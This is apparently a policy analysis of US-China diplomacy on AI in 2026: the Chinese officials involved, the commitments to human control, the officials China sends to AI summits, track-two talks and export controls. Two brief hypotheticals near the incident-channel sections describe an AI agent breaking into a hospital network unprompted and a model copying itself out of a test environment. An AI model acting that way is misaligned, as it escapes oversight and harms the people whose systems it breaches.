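Wang was speaking to John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. Wang was publicly telling Americans that China saw itself as an equal in AI and expected a say in the rules. This was not a round of talks, because neither Thornton nor Friedman could negotiate for the United States.

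In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials said nothing this specific in public about the dialogue.

Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent described a narrower agreement to the American broadcaster CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military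 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, the Trump administration's term for AI | AI dialogue |
| Next round | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control |
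| International rules | Trump opposes global regulation of AI | Wang wants globally applicable rules; the foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre |

The wording on the dialogue comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. Trump's position on global rules comes from EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

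The difference over military AI is the most important. After Lima, both governments published the nuclear commitment in nearly the same words, so each could hold the other to it. Bessent's version would go much further because it covers every kind of weapon. But China has not confirmed it, so for now it is an American official's account of a private conversation.

### Who does what

Xi makes China's commitments on AI in talks with the United States. Both the nuclear statement and the incident channel came out of his meetings with an American president, although He Lifeng and Bessent had prepared the channel a few days earlier. Premier Li Qiang has had little part in the talks with Washington. His main role in AI diplomacy was to propose the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement Wang signed.

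Wang explains the policy to foreigners and handles AI as part of overall relations with the United States. Chinese media vary the titles they give him. When he spoke about AI in October, Xinhua called him foreign minister and a Politburo member. When he met an American delegation three weeks later, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026) listed his Party posts, including director of the foreign affairs commission's office, but not his post as foreign minister.

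Each of the four vice-premiers handles part of the subject. He Lifeng manages the economic relationship with Washington and took on AI as part of that role. Zhang Guoqing, who oversees industry, attended the Paris AI summit in 2025. Ding Xuexiang, the most senior of the four, oversees science and technology. At Davos in January 2025, he compared AI to a car that should not go fast on a motorway unless its driver can control the brakes.

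Within the foreign ministry, the North American department ran the Geneva talks and the arms control department deals with military AI. China's mission in New York handles UN resolutions. The ministry's spokespeople take questions on all of this work, but they have had less of it to cover since September 2026. On 8 October, a reporter asked Mao when the new AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she told him to ask China's "competent department" (Beijing Daily, 2026).

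She did not name the department. It is probably the commerce ministry, which had announced the New York talks and promised to keep in close touch with the Americans about the next steps. The ministry has long experience negotiating with Washington but little to do with regulating AI models, and it was not among the seven bodies that signed the 2023 measures on generative AI.

If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's network without being told to, the Cyberspace Administration would have the company's filings, the police would investigate, and the industry ministry would know the company best. Any of them might learn of the attack before the commerce ministry did. Someone in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether to warn Washington, and each agency could easily wait for another to act. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds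 Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. On that view, even dull meetings between middle-ranking officials are useful, because the officials learn whom to call.

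### The officials China sends to AI summits

| Meeting | Chinese representative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | China signed the declaration |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier, Politburo member and Xi's special representative | China signed; the United States and Britain did not |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization |
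| Shanghai, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Xi announced its establishment |

Wu is a computer scientist and a former president of Zhejiang University, so he could follow a technical discussion about AI models better than most politicians. But as a vice-minister, he could promise little beyond what Beijing had already approved. The Bletchley declaration, which recognised that the most advanced models could cause serious harm, needed only general agreement. On the second day of the summit, other governments announced a narrower arrangement on testing models, which China did not join.

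Zhang far outranked Wu, and the French could tell from his title of special representative that he spoke for Xi personally. The United States sent its vice-president to both meetings, so the rank of the other guests does not fully explain the difference. China probably cared more about AI diplomacy by 2025, and it was also on better terms with France than with Britain.

Sending a high-ranking official shows how much China values a meeting, including its relations with the host, but not how much it is willing to accept. China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley and a vice-premier to Paris and signed both texts, but neither bound it to anything specific. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. Dates also affect whom China sends. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 fell in the week of Chinese New Year, when senior leaders rarely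 travel.

The premier and then Xi appeared at the meetings in Shanghai, where China was host and controlled the agenda. Hosts normally send their leaders, but the contrast suggests that China gives more political backing to institutions it is building than to those it was invited to join.

### Fu Ying's unofficial channel

Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister until 2013 and then chaired the NPC's Foreign Affairs Committee. She now works at Tsinghua University and holds no government post. Since 2019 she has helped lead discussions on AI and national security between Chinese experts and a group convened by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Diplomats call such meetings "track two", because the participants can explore ideas without committing their governments.

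In a 2020 article, Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, proposed that the two countries discuss which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. The two governments had no official talks on AI at the time. Four years later the presidents issued the nuclear statement. The private discussions may have helped officials on both sides get used to the subject, but American diplomats had also been publicly asking for such a commitment, so Fu's contribution to the statement is hard to measure.

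She also says things in public that a serving official might avoid. Just before the Paris summit, she sat on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led an international report on AI safety. She regretted that relations between China and the United States were getting worse as the science advanced, because this made it harder to manage the risks together. She defended open-source AI, arguing that more people can find and fix its problems.

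As a former vice-minister, she is unlikely to contradict the leadership on a subject this sensitive, so foreigners should not take her for an independent critic. Her defence of open models also suited Chinese companies, which were releasing many of them. She is useful because she can test an idea with Americans and report their reaction in Beijing, and the government loses nothing if the idea fails.

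### Did the choice of diplomats limit the talks?

The Geneva talks are the main evidence for this claim. Yang was a career diplomat, and his department deals with countries rather than technologies. He could state China's position on American restrictions, but he could not order the Cyberspace Administration to share its test results or the industry ministry to change its standards. The talks produced no technical results and did not continue. Two years later, a vice-premier who can give instructions to ministries agreed to an incident channel at his first session on AI.

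However, four of the agencies that do have technical authority attended the Geneva talks, and Beijing could have let them lead a detailed exchange if it had wanted one. China's choice of a diplomat also partly matched the American side, which was led by the State Department and the National Security Council. When Washington gave the subject to its treasury secretary, China assigned his usual counterpart.

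The later progress did not depend on technical knowledge either. He Lifeng is an economic planner and former head of the NDRC, and Bessent used to run a hedge fund. Their presidents trusted them, and with a state visit a few days away, both had a reason to agree on something. The nuclear statement also depended far more on a decision from Xi than on the work of engineers.

Yang's lack of authority probably limited what the Geneva talks could achieve, but it mostly reflected how little the leaders wanted from them. Technical authority will matter more from now on. Negotiators can announce an incident channel without defining an incident, but the people who operate it will have to agree on what counts. For example, they will have to decide whether to include a model that copies itself out of a test environment but does no damage.

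### Do export controls decide what China will discuss?

At the Geneva talks, China complained about American restrictions, and its public account included both that complaint and its views on governance. In 2025 it learned that bargaining could ease such restrictions. After the Busan meeting, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. Beijing therefore has a good reason to keep AI in the trade channel, where its negotiators can raise chips and safety in the same meeting.

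So far, though, new American chip controls have not stopped China from talking about AI safety, as they should have if controls decided the agenda. Xi agreed to the nuclear statement in 2024, after two years of American limits on advanced chips, and to the incident channel in 2026, while the limits were still in force. On the day he met Trump in Shenzhen, a new American rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety, and Xinhua's report of his remarks does not mention chips.

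Three days earlier, a reporter had asked Mao whether the coming summit would be affected by an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. China News Service reported that she criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, then said only that the two sides were in communication about the leaders' meeting. She did not link the agreement to the summit, though she had an easy opportunity to do so.

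The chip controls may still limit how far the talks can go. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought the new curbs could threaten the improvement in relations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Chinese officials might reasonably hesitate to show American experts how they test their best models while Washington is trying to slow the development of those models.

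Both governments also have their own reasons to keep the agenda short. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. That month China's foreign ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha. Even if all chip restrictions were lifted, neither side would be likely to propose limiting how powerful its own models can become.
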